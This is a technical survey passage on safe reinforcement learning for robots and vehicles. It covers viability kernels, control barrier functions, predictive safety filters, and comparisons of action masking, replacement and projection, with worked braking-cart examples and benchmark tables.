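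Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a graded version of the same calculation. Let h(s) be a signal that is positive when the state breaks a rule. The *safety value* V*(s) is the worst value of h that the system meets from s onwards if it behaves as safely as possible. When each action has only one possible outcome,

V*(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V*(s′) }

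For the vehicle, let h = −d. The gap is smallest once the vehicle has stopped, so V* = v(v − 1)/2 − d, which is at most 0 exactly when the state is in the kernel. The state (10,3) has a value of −7, so the vehicle stops with 7 units to spare, while (2,3) has a value of 1 and is outside the kernel.

Repeated updates with this equation do not always converge to the right answer. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, therefore use a discounted version from earlier work by Fisac and colleagues. They apply it to a warehouse robot that must not undo finished steps of its task, for example by dropping an item it has just picked up. With the sign changed to match the equation above, it is

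V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }

Its solution approaches V* as γ approaches 1, but a low γ gives too much weight to the present. For (2,3), the formula gives γ² − 2(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this is 0.61, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. With γ = 0.5 it is −0.75, so a vehicle that is certain to crash appears safe.

### The same requirement in robotics and control

The kernel takes its name from *viability theory*, a branch of mathematics that dates from 1976 and studies how systems can evolve while staying within constraints. Roboticists arrived at a similar idea by defining the states to avoid. *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever it does, given how both the robot and the obstacles move. If collisions are the only failures and the outcome of each action is certain,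 these are exactly the states outside the kernel. *The region of inevitable collision* notes that the region grows with the square of the speed, as it does in the braking example. If the vehicle in that example could go fast enough, it would need a gap of 45 at a speed of 10 and 190 at a speed of 20.

*Priority-based coordination of mobile robots (2014)* uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. A state is *brake safe* if all the robots can brake as hard as possible from it without colliding. For the vehicle facing a wall, the brake-safe set is the same as the kernel, but it is smaller when steering would help. For example, a car that needs 40 m to stop and has an obstacle 30 m ahead is not brake safe, even if the next lane is free. The brake-safe set is controlled invariant because a robot that has started to brake can keep braking, so the induction argument applies. A robot may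 accelerate only if the next step is free of collisions in the worst case and ends in a brake-safe state.

A similar idea appears in factories and computer systems as *supervisory control*. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham survey this theory, which they founded. It covers systems that change through sudden events. A supervisor can forbid some events, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. It therefore has to keep the system away from any state where an event it cannot forbid could cause a failure. Unlike an agent in an MDP, the supervisor cannot make an event happen, so it could forbid the vehicle to accelerate but not force it to brake.

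In predictive control, the same requirement is called *recursive feasibility*. A predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. A plan is feasible if it stays within every limit. The controller is recursively feasible if, after carrying out the first part of a feasible plan, it can always find another feasible plan.

Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, used miniature race cars to study the difference between feasible and recursively feasible plans. The original planner joined short stretches of constant speed and steering, discarded every plan that left the track and chose the one that made the most progress. The chosen plan was often not recursively feasible because, for example, it ended on the track with the car going too fast for the next bend. Liniger and Lygeros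 therefore allowed only plans that stay in the viability kernel, which ensures that another plan exists as long as the car behaves as the model predicts. This also left fewer plans to examine. Preliminary tests suggested that planning during the race took about a tenth of the time, but the method needed far more computation beforehand.

Systems that learn in fixed-length episodes can fail at the end of an episode for the same reason. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) starts with a list of the unsafe states at the last step and works backwards. At each earlier step, it adds the states in which every action might lead to a state already on the list, and it calls all the listed states *potentially unsafe*. This method does not count the braking vehicle's state (2,3) as potentially unsafe one step before the end, even though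 the vehicle then brakes to (0,2) and the episode ends with no gap left and the vehicle still moving at speed 2. A real vehicle would hit the wall a moment later, so the designer should require every episode to end inside the kernel.

### What the computation costs

Most robots have continuous states, so the deletion algorithm needs a grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. The standard race car model in Liniger and Lygeros has six variables, which they reduced to four for planning by replacing the car's three velocities with a single choice from a list of speed and steering combinations. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and even ten values per variable would require 100 trillion points.

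*A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel (2013)* reduces the computation needed for linear systems by computing the kernel in a smaller space and mapping the result back. The resulting set lies inside the true kernel, so the error may restrict the machine more than necessary but doesn't make it less safe. Tabbara and colleagues tested their method for nonlinear systems on five systems with at most five state variables. Computing a guaranteed kernel on a grid is therefore realistic for a simplified car but not for a whole robot arm.

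A coarse grid can also give wrong answers. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms (2017)* describes a widely used algorithm by Saint-Pierre that approaches the kernel from outside. Its result usually includes some states that are not viable, though their share falls as the grid becomes finer. Suppose the gap in the braking example can be any number and a grid cell covers gaps from 2.5 to 3.5. At speed 3, the vehicle needs a gap of at least 3, so the centre of the cell is safe. But a vehicle that starts with a gap of 2.6 and brakes at every step moves 2, then 1, and hits the wall.

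Tabbara and colleagues avoid this mistake by considering every state the system could reach from anywhere in a cell. If they can't show that a cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, they split it and try again. In the example, the upper half of the cell is safe.

Liniger and Lygeros treat the grid error as an opponent that can shift the car slightly at every step. They keep a grid point only if the car can stay on the track whatever the opponent does. In simulation and on the real track, this led to safer driving and slightly longer lap times. Their calculation lets the controller see the opponent's move before choosing its own. In an MDP the controller has to choose first, which is harder. For example, if a person is about to step left or right, a cart that moves second can always take the free side, but a cart that must move first may have no safe direction.

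A neural network can approximate the kernel for larger systems, but with no guarantee of accuracy. In an emergency-braking test, the method from *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* learned a boundary that followed the true one over most of the state space. The mismatch elsewhere matters because wherever the learned boundary is too generous, it includes states from which the car cannot stop in time.

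The boundary does not always have to be right everywhere. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider a fixed controller and a filter that replaces each action it rejects with the nearest one it accepts. The filter needs to reject only the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the controller's choice as the nearest safe action. For example, if the braking vehicle's controller always keeps its speed in state (3,2), the filter can wrongly accept acceleration there without causing harm. In a small test with one state variable, the filter rejected 43% of the safe state–action pairs, yet its actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the action range on average. Which unsafe actions the filter must reject depends on the controller, so a new controller may need a new filter.

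### Rules that conflict

An empty action set sometimes means the rules contradict each other. In the motorway example, the keep-right rule allowed only "right", but a car just behind in the right lane made that move unsafe.

Applying the deletion algorithm here would rule out almost all driving in the middle lane. It would delete the state with the other car alongside, then every state from which traffic could lead to it, and another driver can move up in the right lane at almost any time. It would be unreasonable for a car to avoid the middle lane just because it might have to break the keep-right rule for a few seconds.

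The rules therefore need priorities. The designer computes the kernel from the rules that must never be broken, such as avoiding collisions, and then applies the other rules in order of importance within each safe action set. If a rule would remove every remaining action, the car ignores it for that step. On the motorway, "keep lane" is the only safe action because a fast car is approaching on the left. The keep-right rule would remove that action, so the car ignores the rule and stays in its lane. This procedure always leaves at least one action if the car starts in the kernel.

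In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues also distinguish hard constraints from soft ones during training and give the hard ones priority. A designer can instead write exceptions into the rules, such as "keep right unless it is unsafe". Such exceptions are easier to explain to a passenger, but even five rules form ten pairs that might conflict.

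Priorities do not help when both rules are essential. Suppose a cart must stop whenever a person is within half a metre, but must never stand in front of a fire door. If someone steps that close while the cart is at the door, it has no permitted action. Deletion is sensible here because it keeps the cart away from the door whenever a person could get that close. The cart loses a route but never has to break either rule.

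Lower-priority rules can also cause harm if the designer treats them as fixed. Massiani and colleagues prove that removing safe actions does no harm as long as every state keeps at least one. If a state loses all its safe actions, the algorithm has to run again. Suppose a comfort rule forbids braking at speed 3. Once the vehicle reaches that speed, it can only continue until it hits the wall, so the algorithm deletes every state with speed 3. Accelerating from speed 2 is then never safe, so the comfort rule also limits the vehicle's speed to 2.

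### Outside the kernel

A machine can end up outside the kernel because its model was wrong, its brakes were weaker than expected, or someone switched it on in a bad position. It must still choose an action, and researchers disagree about what it should aim for.

Yu and colleagues minimise the worst single violation from that point on. Ganai and colleagues object that this ignores every smaller violation and does nothing to drive the system back to the kernel, so they minimise the discounted total of all violations instead.

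Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a person but is only 0.6 m away, a violation of 0.4 m. The table shows four ways it might continue, with no discounting.

| Plan | Violation at each step (m) | Worst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave directly | 0.4, 0.2, then 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Linger nearby | 0.4, then 0.3 for 100 steps | 0.4 | 30.4 |
| Squeeze past the person | 0.4, 0.9, then 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
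| Edge round slowly | 0.4 for four steps, then 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

If the robot can leave directly, minimising the total violation works better than minimising the worst violation, which is the same whether the robot leaves or lingers. But if the direct way is blocked and the robot must choose between the last two plans, minimising the total makes it squeeze past with 10 cm to spare. When a single close approach can injure someone, minimising the worst violation is safer, with the total used to break ties.

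Ganai and colleagues prove that their criterion brings the system back to the kernel whenever this is possible, but only if outcomes are certain and the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. Suppose a robot can stay where it is, with a violation of 0.3 at every step, or leave through a spot with a violation of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the discounted violations add up to 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 if the robot stays and 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02 if it leaves, so it leaves. With γ = 0.5, they add up to 0.6 if it stays and 0.7 if it leaves, so it stays forever.

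Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the probability of failure instead. If no action keeps this probability below a threshold, the agent takes the least unsafe one. This helps when a crash may still be avoidable, but it doesn't distinguish between actions when a crash is certain. In (2,3), the vehicle hits the wall whether it brakes or keeps its speed. If it brakes twice, it hits the wall at speed 1, with a ninth of the energy it would have at speed 3. To distinguish between braking and keeping its speed, the agent needs a signal that measures the severity of the crash.

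Xiong and colleagues' algorithm maximises reward in these states without regard to safety, because no action is certain to avoid the unsafe region. This may be acceptable in a proof about how quickly an agent learns to stay away from such states, but it would be a poor rule for the vehicle in (2,3), which might earn more reward by going faster.

When transitions are random, a machine may have to spend all its time outside the kernel. Lee and colleagues give an example with two states between a failure on the left and a goal on the right. In the left-hand state, the robot chooses a direction and moves that way with probability p, or the other way with probability 1 − p. In the right-hand state, it has no choice of action, and it either reaches the goal with probability 1 − p or returns to the left-hand state. Every action in the left-hand state carries some risk of failure, so neither state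 is in the kernel. The designer has to accept some probability of failure, and Lee and colleagues show that this can make learning unstable.

Let p be 0.8, let the permitted probability of failure be 0.9, and suppose the robot's goal is to finish as quickly as possible. If its plan is to always go right, moving left once and then following the plan gives a failure probability of 0.889. This is within the limit and ends the run sooner, so the robot changes its plan to "left". But always going left gives a failure probability of 0.952, which is over the limit, so the robot changes back to "right", and the cycle repeats forever.

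The limit of 0.9 is far too high for a real robot, but the cycle arises more generally because the set of allowed actions depends on the policy. This is also true of Kalweit and colleagues' comfort rule, which uses predicted lane changes. Lee and colleagues say that the comfort-rule paper's examples do not show the instability, and that in practice it is easy to mistake for ordinary randomness in learning. The safe action set avoids this problem because it depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on what the agent plans to do later.

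### Is there always a safe action?

A robot does not always have a safe action. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* finds that a robot among moving obstacles cannot in general be sure of staying safe forever, and achieves this guarantee only in two special cases. Whether a safe action exists depends largely on how failure is defined. For example, a person can walk into a stationary cart. If any contact counts as a failure and people can reach the cart, its viability kernel (the set of states from which it can stay safe forever) may be empty. If only contact with a *moving* cart counts, stopping in time is always safe.

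Which states are safe depends on the model. Suppose the braking vehicle's brakes sometimes do nothing for a step. If this can happen any number of times in a row, the algorithm deletes every state in which the vehicle is moving, so the vehicle can never safely set off. If it can happen at most once during a stop, the worst case is a failure at the start, because the vehicle moves by v before it begins to slow down. The smallest safe gap then rises from v(v − 1)/2 to v(v + 1)/2, which at top speed is an increase from 3 to 6. Both answers are mathematically correct, so an engineer has to find out how the brakes actually fail to know which one applies.

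Researchers usually assume in their proofs that a safe action exists. Oh and colleagues assume that the kernel is not empty and that every training run starts inside it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) assume only a small set of starting states known to be safe. Their example is a rover exploring Mars. Before the rover enters a new state, their method checks that it could get back to the known safe area, since a safe patch of ground may be surrounded by dangerous ground.

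Xiong and colleagues assume still less, requiring only that the starting state is not potentially unsafe, whereas Amani and colleagues had earlier assumed that the agent knows a safe action in every state. Xiong and colleagues show that their condition holds exactly when some policy never reaches an unsafe state. But an agent that does not know its surroundings cannot find such a policy without making some mistakes.

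Designing a machine that people will use includes making the assumption true. Suppose the braking vehicle detects the wall only when the gap is at most r. At speed 3 it needs a gap of 3 to stop, but a sensor with a range of 3 is not enough. If the gap is r + 1, the vehicle does not detect the wall and may move another 3 units, which leaves a gap of r − 2. This gap must be at least 3, so the sensor needs a range of at least 5. If the designer limits the speed to 2, a range of 2 is enough.

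## Masking, replacing and projecting actions

Once a designer knows which actions are safe in each state, the controller must be restricted to them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts the methods for doing this into three groups. *Masking* lets the agent choose only from allowed actions. *Replacement* lets the agent propose any action and substitutes an allowed one if the proposal is forbidden. *Projection* moves a forbidden proposal to the nearest allowed action. A component that checks proposals and replaces or projects forbidden ones is called a *safety filter*.

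Suppose a cart is driving at 2 m/s towards a wall 6 m away. Its action is an acceleration between −1 m/s² (full braking) and 1 m/s². In this state the allowed interval is [−1, 0.2], but the policy outputs 0.8.

| Method | Acceleration the cart executes |
|---|---|
| Masking, by rescaling the range | 0.08 |
| Replacement with a random allowed action | Anything from −1 to 0.2, on average −0.4 |
| Replacement with a fallback action | −1 |
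| Projection | 0.2 |

The mask in the first row shrinks the full range, which is 2 wide, to the allowed interval, which is 1.2 wide. An output of 0.8 lies 90% of the way along the full range, so it maps to 0.08, which is 90% of the way along the allowed interval. All four results are safe, but they preserve the policy's original output to different degrees.

### The three formulas

Let φ(s,a) be 1 if a check confirms that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never pass an unsafe one. If the agent has a finite list of actions, a mask sets the probability of each rejected action to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

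π_mask(a|s) = φ(s,a) π(a|s) / Σ φ(s,b) π(b|s), summed over all actions b

Replacement executes a if φ(s,a) = 1 and otherwise executes ψ(s), which is either a random allowed action or a fallback action. Projection solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x − a‖ over x, subject to φ(s,x) = 1

Suppose the cart can choose only −1, 0 or 0.8, and its policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The methods then produce these probabilities:

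| Method | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Masking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Random replacement | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fallback of −1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Only masking preserves the policy's three-to-one preference for 0 over −1. Projection also needs a measure of distance between actions. Accelerations have one, but it is hard to say whether "wait" or "open the gripper" is closer to "turn left".

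Some designs combine the methods. Krasowski and colleagues describe a system by Alshiekh and colleagues in which the agent ranks several actions and the filter executes the highest-ranked safe one. In another, by Shao and colleagues, the filter checks random actions near an unsafe proposed action, executes the nearest safe one, and uses a fallback if none is safe.

### Control barrier functions

For projection, the designer has to describe the allowed set in a form that an optimisation program can use. One way is a *control barrier function* B(s), a number that is positive inside a controlled invariant set, zero at its edge and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast this number can fall:

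dB/dt ≥ −αB

Here α is a positive constant, though the general theory allows other increasing functions of B in place of αB. B can fall quickly when it is large, but at the edge of the set the right-hand side is zero, so B cannot fall. A system that starts inside the set therefore stays there.

Suppose the cart must stay at least 1 m from the wall. At speed v it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, where b is its strongest braking, so a suitable function for a gap d is

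B = d − 1 − v²/(2b)

With d = 6, v = 2 and b = 1, B is 3. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so dB/dt = −v − va/b = −2 − 2a. If α is 0.8, the condition becomes −2 − 2a ≥ −2.4, or a ≤ 0.2, which is the upper end of the cart's allowed interval. The filter finds the acceleration nearest to 0.8 that meets this condition. For a robot with many joints, the same problem is a quadratic program if the action enters the equations of motion linearly, and standard solvers handle it quickly.

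The optimisation must have a solution in every state the cart can reach, because otherwise the filter has no action to execute. Full braking (a = −b) is a solution whenever B is at least 0, because it gives dB/dt = −v + v = 0, which meets the condition. With the simpler function B = d − 1, a solution may not exist. The rate of change of B is then −v whatever the acceleration, so no action satisfies the condition if the cart reaches the 1 m line while still moving.

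Disturbances can also leave the problem without a solution. Suppose a sloping floor can add up to 0.1 m/s² to the cart's acceleration. The designer then has to calculate B with b = 0.9, which lowers the limit in this state from 0.2 to 0. Lowering it only to 0.1 would not be enough, because at the edge the cart would need a net acceleration of −1 m/s² and could achieve only −0.9.

Finding B is easy for a cart and a wall. Krasowski and colleagues point out that it is much harder when obstacles move, and that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The condition also applies at every instant, but a computer holds each action until its next update, so the designer needs a margin for the time between updates.

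### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* does not need a formula for the whole safe set. It searches for a plan of L actions, a₀ to a_{L−1}, that meets these conditions:

- The model predicts each state from the previous state and action.
- Every predicted state satisfies the constraints.
- The last state lies in a *terminal set*, a small controlled invariant set that the designer already knows, such as standing still at least 1 m from the wall.

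Among all such plans, the filter picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. It executes only that action and then plans again from the new state.

Suppose the cart makes one decision per second and plans four steps ahead. For a proposal of 0.8, the best plan is 0.33, −1, −1 and −0.33, which stops the cart exactly 1 m from the wall, so the cart accelerates at 0.33. This is more than the barrier function allowed because the plan delays braking as long as possible. A shorter plan restricts the cart more. With three steps, the highest first action is 0. With two steps, only full braking works, and with one step there is no plan because the cart cannot stop from 2 m/s in one second.

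As long as the model is accurate, the filter has the recursive feasibility that Liniger and Lygeros required of their race cars. After the cart executes the action 0.33, it can carry out the remaining three actions and then stand still, which is again a valid four-step plan. If the solver fails anyway, for example because of a rounding error, the cart follows the rest of its last plan. If disturbances are possible, the plan must work for every disturbance within a stated bound.

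Moving obstacles weaken this argument because a place that is safe to stop now may not be safe when the cart gets there. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when the terminal set changes with time.

### How changing actions affects learning

A filter also changes the experience the agent learns from. Suppose that early in training the cart's proposals are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so 40% of them are above 0.2. Projection turns all of these into exactly 0.2, so the cart tries that one value 40% of the time and values below it only 60% of the time. A fallback similarly concentrates attempts at −1. Random replacement spreads the extra attempts evenly, which helps the agent explore but gives it less chance to use what it has learned.

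Actions on the boundary can also leave only a small set of allowed actions at the next step. After the cart accelerates at 0.33 in the predictive example, its only allowed action is full braking. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly made the allowed set very small. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the boundary, with the agent learning how far.

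Projection can also remove the learning signal. Many algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, which measures how a small change in the action would change the expected reward. But the filter turns 0.8 and 0.7 into the same 0.2, so both lead to the same reward, and the gradient is zero and can't move the policy back towards the allowed interval. The action-generating network of Brahmanage and colleagues avoids this because it maps each output of the policy to a different action. It can still produce a forbidden action, so they keep a projection step to correct it.

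*On-policy* algorithms such as PPO have a further problem, because they assume that the current policy chose the actions in their training data. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions that came from elsewhere. How to record a changed action therefore depends on the algorithm. Suppose the policy proposes 0.8, the filter executes 0.2, the reward is 5 and the designer charges a penalty of 1 for each correction. Krasowski and colleagues compare four kinds of record:

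| Record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.8 | 5 |
| Adaption penalty | 0.8 | 4 |
| Safe action | 0.2 | 5 |
| Both | One entry for 0.8 and one for 0.2 | 4 and 5 |

The naive record treats the filter as part of the environment, so proposing 0.8 has the effects of 0.2. Oh and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, an agent that learns in this environment can still find the best safe policy. The penalty discourages the agent from proposing unsafe actions. The safe-action record contains the action that was executed, but treats it as the policy's choice even when the policy proposed a different one.

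Algorithms that learn Q-values must also apply the mask when they take the maximum Q-value over next-state actions in each update. If a forbidden action has an estimated Q-value of 12 and the best allowed action has 9, an update that uses 12 includes reward that the agent can never collect.

### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare all three methods on the same tasks. In one task, the agent balances a pendulum. In the other, it keeps a simulated quadrotor steady at a target point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables and two actions. All the methods used the same controlled invariant set. The researchers trained five agents with ten random seeds each: PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, DQN (discrete), TD3 (continuous) and SAC (continuous).

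No filtered or masked agent left the safe set. Most methods ended with nearly the same reward on the pendulum, but the quadrotor was harder. The table gives the average reward after training with naive records for three of the five agents. Values closer to zero are better.

| Method | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Fallback replacement | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
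| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| No safety method | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |

Without a safety method, the trained continuous agents broke the limits in about 95% of steps, while the discrete PPO agent never broke them. Random replacement had the best average across all five agents during training, but the ranking depends heavily on the algorithm. Among the four safety methods, masking came last with continuous PPO and first with TD3.

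The choice of what to record had a clearer effect. With continuous PPO and random replacement, adding the penalty raised the reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and cut the share of corrected actions from 23% to 10%. Recording the safe action instead lowered the reward to −0.43 and raised the share of corrected actions to 86%. This poor result is expected for an on-policy algorithm, because random replacements are often actions the policy would hardly ever choose. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and recording the safe action only for off-policy algorithms.

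Both tasks are small, and converting the safe set into the form their checks needed took too much computation for larger systems. Their continuous mask was also crude because it could only represent boxes.

### Masks for continuous actions

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended masks to other convex sets, which have no holes or dents. They proposed three kinds:

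- **Ray mask.** This draws a line from the centre of the allowed set through the policy's action and shrinks distances along it until the whole range fits. For the cart, the centre is −0.4. In the direction of 0.8, the allowed set extends 0.6 from the centre and the full range extends 1.4. The action is 1.2 from the centre, so the cart executes −0.4 + 1.2 × 0.6/1.4 = 0.11.
- **Generator mask.** This requires a *zonotope*, a shape made by adding up line segments called generators around a centre. The policy chooses a number between −1 and 1 for each segment. The cart's interval has one segment, so an output of 0.8 gives −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.08.
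- **Distributional mask.** This cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the allowed set and scales up the rest. It draws actions with a random walk inside the set.

The ray mask sends different outputs to different actions, so it avoids projection's problem of sending many outputs to the same action. Stolz and colleagues prove that it also leaves PPO's gradient formula unchanged, so engineers can add it to existing software without rewriting the learning algorithm.

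They tested the masks with PPO on four tasks. In Seeker, a point has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilising a quadrotor, one in a plane and one in three dimensions. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk with a limit on the combined effort of its six motors, and any action over the limit ends the episode. The table shows the average return after training, where higher is better.

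| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | −71 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 19 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −14 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Too slow to train |

Masks clearly outperformed replacement on Seeker and Walker2D, but not on the quadrotors. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks help most when the allowed set is not too small. The allowed set fills about 70% of the action space in Seeker and between 25% and 28% for the quadrotors. Walker2D does not fit this pattern, because its allowed set fills only about 8% of the space, yet masks still outperformed replacement by a wide margin. Its set is the same in every state, which may make learning with the mask easier. The ray mask's lead over the generator mask on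 Walker2D is uncertain, because results varied widely between runs. The policy also had a harder task with the generator mask, because it had to choose 36 numbers to control six motors.

Besides its speed, the distributional mask had another flaw, which was that its updates used the probabilities of the original distribution although the actions came from the truncated one. Suppose the cart's policy is a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Only 2.3% of it lies in the allowed interval, and the average of that part is 0.09. If the cart tries 0.1 and does well, its policy should shift slightly upwards, because 0.1 is above the average of the actions it can actually take. An update based on the original distribution instead pushes the policy strongly downwards, because 0.1 is far below 0.8.

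In later work on truncated distributions, Stolz and colleagues correct these probabilities. Exact formulas exist when the allowed set is a box. For other convex shapes, they use a box inside the set, a box around it, or a mixture of the two. They also speed up sampling by drawing from the original distribution up to 100 times and starting the random walk only if every draw falls outside the set. For the cart, the random walk is needed about 10% of the time.

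The correction made a large difference on two- and three-dimensional versions of Seeker with several obstacles, where agents failed to learn the task without it. The surrounding box often gave the best returns even though it was the least accurate estimate in most numerical tests, possibly because very small probabilities make the other estimates unstable. On the quadrotor with PPO, exact formulas for boxes worked best, but for polytopes the uncorrected version did slightly better than the approximate corrections.

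### What happens without a mask

Some designers leave forbidden actions available and rely on the agent to learn that they are useless. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain why this can fail. Suppose "descend" works only at a staircase at the end of a long corridor. Each time the agent tries it in the corridor, training lowers the action's probability. Because the agent uses the same network weights everywhere, the probability also falls at the staircase before the agent reaches it.

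They prove a bound for a simplified network in which each action's score is a weighted sum of shared features. If the agent starts with n equally likely actions, the probability of the valid action at the unvisited state s\* after T updates satisfies

π_T(a|s\*) ≤ e^(−K_T)/n

K_T adds up the effects of the updates so far. It grows when the features at s\* resemble those of the states where the action failed. A bonus for random behaviour keeps the action's probability at s\* above a minimum but does not stop the updates from lowering it.

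In Craftax, a video game with 43 actions, agents trained without a mask became less likely to choose "descend" at staircases, with the probability falling from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The agents without a mask eventually recovered, and the largest network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, so the lack of a mask mainly slowed learning. A robot that can release its gripper only over a table might face the same delay, and training time is far more expensive on physical machines than in a game.

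Agents trained with a mask can come to depend on it. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the score fell from 45.6 to −0.9, because the agent had never had to learn which actions were valid. They therefore trained the network to predict validity as well, with extra weight on mistakes that would change the agent's behaviour most. This agent scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its own predictions, a loss of 11%. They report a loss of 2%, but that figure compares 43.2 with the score of the agent that never had a mask.

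Predicted masks are useful when a program cannot determine directly from sensor data which actions are allowed. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to turn images into statements such as "this square is empty" and check each action's preconditions against them. If a statement is wrong, the mask can allow a forbidden action.

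### Restoring the gradient under projection

Projection remains attractive for robots that already have a barrier function. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exact filter for execution and compensates for the missing gradient during training. In its task, three carriers move one object together, so each carrier's movement affects the others' safety. A single filter adjusts all the robots' actions at once. If one carrier is a person, the filter treats that person's movement as fixed.

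When a constraint is active, exact projection removes the part of the gradient that points across the boundary and keeps the part that runs along it. During training, SAGE first passes each proposal a through a softer version, which for a single limit of 0.2 is

minimise ½(x − a)² + ½κ·max(x − 0.2, 0)²

For a = 0.8, the softened proposal is (0.8 + 0.2κ)/(1 + κ), which equals 0.3 when κ = 5. If the policy's proposal drops to 0.7, the softened proposal falls to 0.283, whereas exact projection gives 0.2 in both cases. The gradient is therefore 1/(1 + κ), or about 0.17, instead of zero. Random exploration is added to the softened proposal, and the exact filter corrects the result before the robot moves. SAGE also adjusts each robot's learning step so that it conflicts less with what would help the team.

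Li and colleagues compared the variants in nine simulated scenarios with gates, corridors and a maze:

| Method | Success | Collision steps per 1,000 | Dropped loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Exact filter only | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| Filter and softened proposals | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% |
| Full SAGE | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The filter prevented nearly all collisions but more than doubled the share of dropped loads, because it accounts for clearances but not grip. SAGE reversed most of this increase, though it still dropped more loads than the unfiltered robots. If a falling load can injure someone, the designer should add a grip constraint rather than rely on training to prevent drops.

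Some collisions remained because the filter relies on an approximate prediction of the next step, and its guarantee holds only when the allowed set is not empty. Li and colleagues also had two humanoid robots carry a board with a person, in two formations with four trials each. The smallest clearances were 9.6 and 9.1 cm. The system can therefore run on real robots, but eight trials are too few to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

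### Choosing a method

Masking is usually the best choice when there are few actions. The lane-changing car of Kalweit and colleagues needs only three checks per decision, and a mask preserves the policy's preferences among the actions that pass. But the number of checks grows with the number of actions. A seven-joint arm with five speeds per joint has 78,125 combinations, so at one millisecond per check, one decision would take 78 seconds. Replacing an infeasible action with a fallback needs only one check per decision, because only the proposed action is tested.

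Coarser action lists save time but reduce performance. Krasowski and colleagues cite a driving study by Wang in which an agent using masking over three actions reached the goal less often than one using projection over continuous actions, possibly because three actions were too few.

With continuous actions, the choice depends on how much of the allowed set the designer can describe:

| Method | What the designer must supply | Main computation |
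|---|---|---|
| Fallback replacement | A check and one safe action | One check per decision |
| Random replacement | A way to draw allowed actions | Depends on the shape of the set |
| Projection | Constraints that a solver can handle | One optimisation for each forbidden proposal |
| Generator mask | A zonotope inside the allowed set | One matrix multiplication |
| Ray mask | A convex set with a known centre and boundary | Finding boundary points |
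| Truncated distribution | The set and the policy's probability inside it | Sampling, which can be slow when that probability is small |

These times exclude the work of finding the allowed set, which often takes longest. Stolz and colleagues report that training on Walker2D took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with standard PPO, 2.7 times as long with the ray mask and about 170 times as long with the original distributional mask. A fallback with a penalty is therefore a sensible starting point for a new robot. A mask is worth the extra work if the fallback interrupts the robot too often and the designer can describe most of the allowed set. If the description covers only a few safe actions, a mask leaves the agent almost nothing to learn from.

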